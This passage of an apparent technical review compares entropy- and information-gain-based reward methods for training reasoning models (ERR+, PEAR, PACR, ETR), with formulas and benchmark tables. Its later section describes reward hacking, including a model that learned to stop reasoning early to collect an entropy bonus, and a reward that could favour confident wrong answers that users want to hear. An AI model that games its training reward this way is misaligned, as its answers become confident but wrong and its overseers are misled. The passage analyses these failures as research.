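$$\text{ERR} = \frac{1}{\log(T+1)} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max(h_{t-1} - h_t - 0.01,\, 0)$$

Here $h_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$, and $T$ is the position where the thinking stage ends. The reward is $1 + 0.3 \times \text{ERR}$, capped at 1.5, for a correct chain and 0.1 for a wrong answer. A second phase of training replaces the ERR bonus with one for brevity, making the reward for a correct chain $1 + 0.3\tanh(-0.5z)$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the chain's length exceeds the group's average.

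The formula adds up drops in token entropy but leaves out rises, so it doesn't measure how far uncertainty has fallen overall. If entropy alternates between 1.0 and 0.2 nats for six tokens, the three drops total 2.4 nats, ignoring the small allowance for noise. A steady fall from 1.0 to 0.2 totals only 0.8 nats, although both sequences start and end at the same values.

The cap should also give nearly every correct chain the same reward, 1.5, so the bonus should hardly distinguish between them. Jiang and colleagues report drops of about 281 nats per GSM8K chain, in chains averaging 1,612 tokens, and a chain of that length reaches the maximum reward after about 12 nats. However, replacing the logarithm with a square root cut average accuracy from 68.4% to 53.3%, even though most chains should still be at the cap after that change. The published formula or settings may therefore differ from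 those used in the code.

### Penalizing uncertain thinking

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, treat the thinking and answer stages differently. They calculate the average token entropy of each stage and reduce the reward for a correct chain by

$$P = \max(0,\, \bar{h}_{\text{think}} - \alpha \bar{h}_{\text{answer}})$$

A correct chain receives a reward of $\min(1, s - P)$, where $s$ is a base score of at most 1 and $P$ is a penalty. A wrong chain receives a small fixed reward. At the paper's usual setting of $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is the drop in average token entropy between the two stages. A chain whose average falls from 0.6 to 0.2 has a penalty of 0.4, while one that stays at 0.3 has none.

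PEAR penalizes one kind of fall in entropy and ERR+ rewards another, yet both shorten reasoning chains. Shorter chains are therefore weak evidence that a particular pattern of change in uncertainty makes reasoning efficient.

Huang and colleagues defend the penalty with an experiment in which they removed tokens from finished chains. Qwen3-4B answered about as accurately as before when they kept only the 60% or 80% of thinking tokens with the lowest entropy, but accuracy fell sharply when they kept 40% or less. However, a model may need an uncertain token to work out what to write next, even if it can answer from the finished chain without that token.

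### Rewarding progress towards the correct answer

Other methods reward the correct-answer gain from each step, so they don't reward certainty in a wrong answer. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates this gain, written $C_k$, by prompting the model for an answer after each step.

One version of PACR rewards a chain for the share of its steps with a positive gain. The other gives each step a score based on its own gain and the gains that follow:

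$$G_k = \sum_{j \geq k} \gamma^{j-k} C_j$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later gains count. PACR rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 within the group and adds them to the ordinary learning signal, so a chain with a wrong final answer can still get credit for useful steps.

Yoon and colleagues prove that the average gain is never negative for steps written by a model that already knows the answer. They also assume that the model's probabilities obey Bayes' theorem. Their proof does not show that a model reasoning without the answer should make steady gains.

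The table compares each of the three methods to training on correctness alone. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The PACR figures are for the step-by-step version.

| Method | Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERR+ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.0% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| ERR+ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 82.5% |
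| ERR+ | Qwen3-4B | 82.3% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| ERR+ | Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| PEAR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| PEAR | Qwen3-4B | 81.1% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| PEAR | Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| PACR | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.2% | 41.7% | 44.2% |
| PACR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.5% | 49.6% | 52.6% |
| PACR | Qwen3-4B, thinking stage off | 26.9% | 54.6% | 57.6% |

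PEAR shortened responses by 38–59% compared with the original models, but was 1.3 to 2.6 points less accurate than training on correctness alone. ERR+ improved both length and accuracy. With ERR+, the smallest model used 5,450 tokens on average, compared with 7,240 after training on correctness alone. However, ERR+'s 68.4% accuracy came from the best of four runs, which averaged 66.1%.

Small benchmarks account for much of PACR's gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 13.3 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 but by an average of only 0.4 points on the other four benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's gains were spread more widely and included 8.2 points on OlympiadBench.

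Related methods use the same idea. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a length penalty among the steps according to how much each contributes to the correct answer. *IG-Search* scores each search a model makes, whether or not its final answer is correct. This helps on hard questions, because when every chain in a group reaches a wrong answer, a reward for correctness alone gives GRPO no training signal.

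An information-gain reward may not need to come from a separately trained model. *CoME* (2026), which trains agents to operate mobile phones, compares trained and untrained models as the source of this reward. The agents chose the right action 66.98% of the time with the trained model and 66.64% with the untrained one.

"Information gain" again refers to different quantities. *Learning to Think* (2025) measures the information gained in the model's parameters and reports about 3.7% better performance than GRPO with twice the token efficiency. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes its reward as progress towards the correct answer, but approximates that progress by the fall in answer entropy. On its own, this approximation would also reward a model for becoming certain of a wrong answer that the user wants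 to hear.

### When the signal becomes the target

The clearest evidence of premature certainty comes from *ETR*, which rewards a downward trend in token entropy. Simply adding up the changes would not capture a trend, because the rises and falls along the way cancel out and leave only the difference between the first and last values. ETR therefore keeps a running trend and adds up its values:

$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + (h_{t-1} - h_t), \qquad R = \sum_t S_t$$

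Here $h_t$ is the next-token entropy after step $t$. With four entropy readings, a fall of 0.8 nats gives a reward of 2.17 if it comes at the first change and 0.80 if it comes at the last. But this adjustment for timing weakens in long chains. If entropy rises by 1 nat for a single step, 50 steps before the end, the reward falls by only 0.005. In a chain of hundreds of steps, the reward depends almost entirely on the first reading and the last few dozen.

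Normally, only correct chains receive this reward. When the researchers removed that condition, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to finish quickly, often before it had found the answer. Its chains on MATH-500 shrank from 4,200 tokens to 700. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 23.3%, compared with 43.3% before training and 56.7% with the full method. Accuracy also fell on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, but it rose on GPQA.

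Jiang and colleagues address this risk by giving their bonus only to correct chains, so training never reinforces entropy drops in chains that end in a wrong answer. This helps, but a habit that increases the bonus can still raise the average reward even if it causes more errors. Under their reward, a model that is right 90% of the time and receives 1.0 for each correct chain and 0.1 for each wrong one averages 0.91. If a habit raises the reward for correct chains to 1.5 but makes the model right only 60% of the time, the average rises to 0.94.

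Something like this may have happened when they divided the sum of entropy drops by the chain's length instead of its logarithm. Average accuracy fell from 63.0% before training to 48.6%, and chains shrank to 2,063 tokens, even though only correct chains received the bonus. Fine-tuning models to stop expressing doubt caused similar harm in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, although every training solution was correct.

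Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to raise entropy artificially so that it could drop again. Total rises stayed about equal to total drops, and the number of changes in direction per chain fell from 1,013 after ordinary GRPO to 610 after ERR+. Neither result rules out the problem, because rises and drops must nearly cancel whenever their totals are much larger than the overall change in entropy, and the chains had also become shorter. The number of changes in direction per token was about the same, at 0.44 and 0.46.

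Two other results are more reassuring. Average token entropy did not collapse in the first phase, falling only from 0.58 to 0.49 nats. Jiang and colleagues also removed the stretches without large drops from correct chains and had the model continue from what was left. It answered correctly 84.3% of the time after the first phase, up from 72.4% before training. This suggests that the drops increasingly marked the parts of the reasoning that mattered.

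Evidence of lost exploration is mixed. Yoon and colleagues found that penalizing steps with below-average gain sped up learning at first but made it level off too early. Rewarding gains without penalizing the other steps raised final accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy falls if PEAR ignores entropy in the answer stage or also penalizes it there, and they set $\alpha$ above zero to stop the model from lowering entropy indiscriminately.

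Published results for PEAR disagree widely. Qwen3-4B trained with PEAR solved 56.7% of AIME 2024 problems in the original paper, 33.3% in the ERR+ paper and 70.0% in the ETR paper. The first two studies trained the model on GSM8K, whose problems are easy, while the ETR study used harder ones. This might explain the 70.0%, but not the gap between 56.7% and 33.3%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

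Some newer rewards penalize confident errors directly. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) elicits answers during the chain and scores each point by its accuracy $A$ and confidence $C$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\Phi = 1.5AC + 0.5A - C$$

A state scores 1 if the model is confident and correct, −1 if it is confident and wrong, and 0 if it is wrong with no confidence. The score therefore rises when the model loses confidence in a wrong answer, even before it finds the right one. A reward for falling entropy would penalize the same step.

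*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds $\alpha e^{-H}$ to the reward for a correct answer and subtracts $\beta e^{-H}$ for a wrong one, where $H$ is an entropy measure of the model's uncertainty. This penalizes confident errors more than uncertain ones, but it doesn't make confidence match accuracy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, lower entropy raises the average reward whenever the model is right more than half the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time would get the highest average reward by being completely certain.
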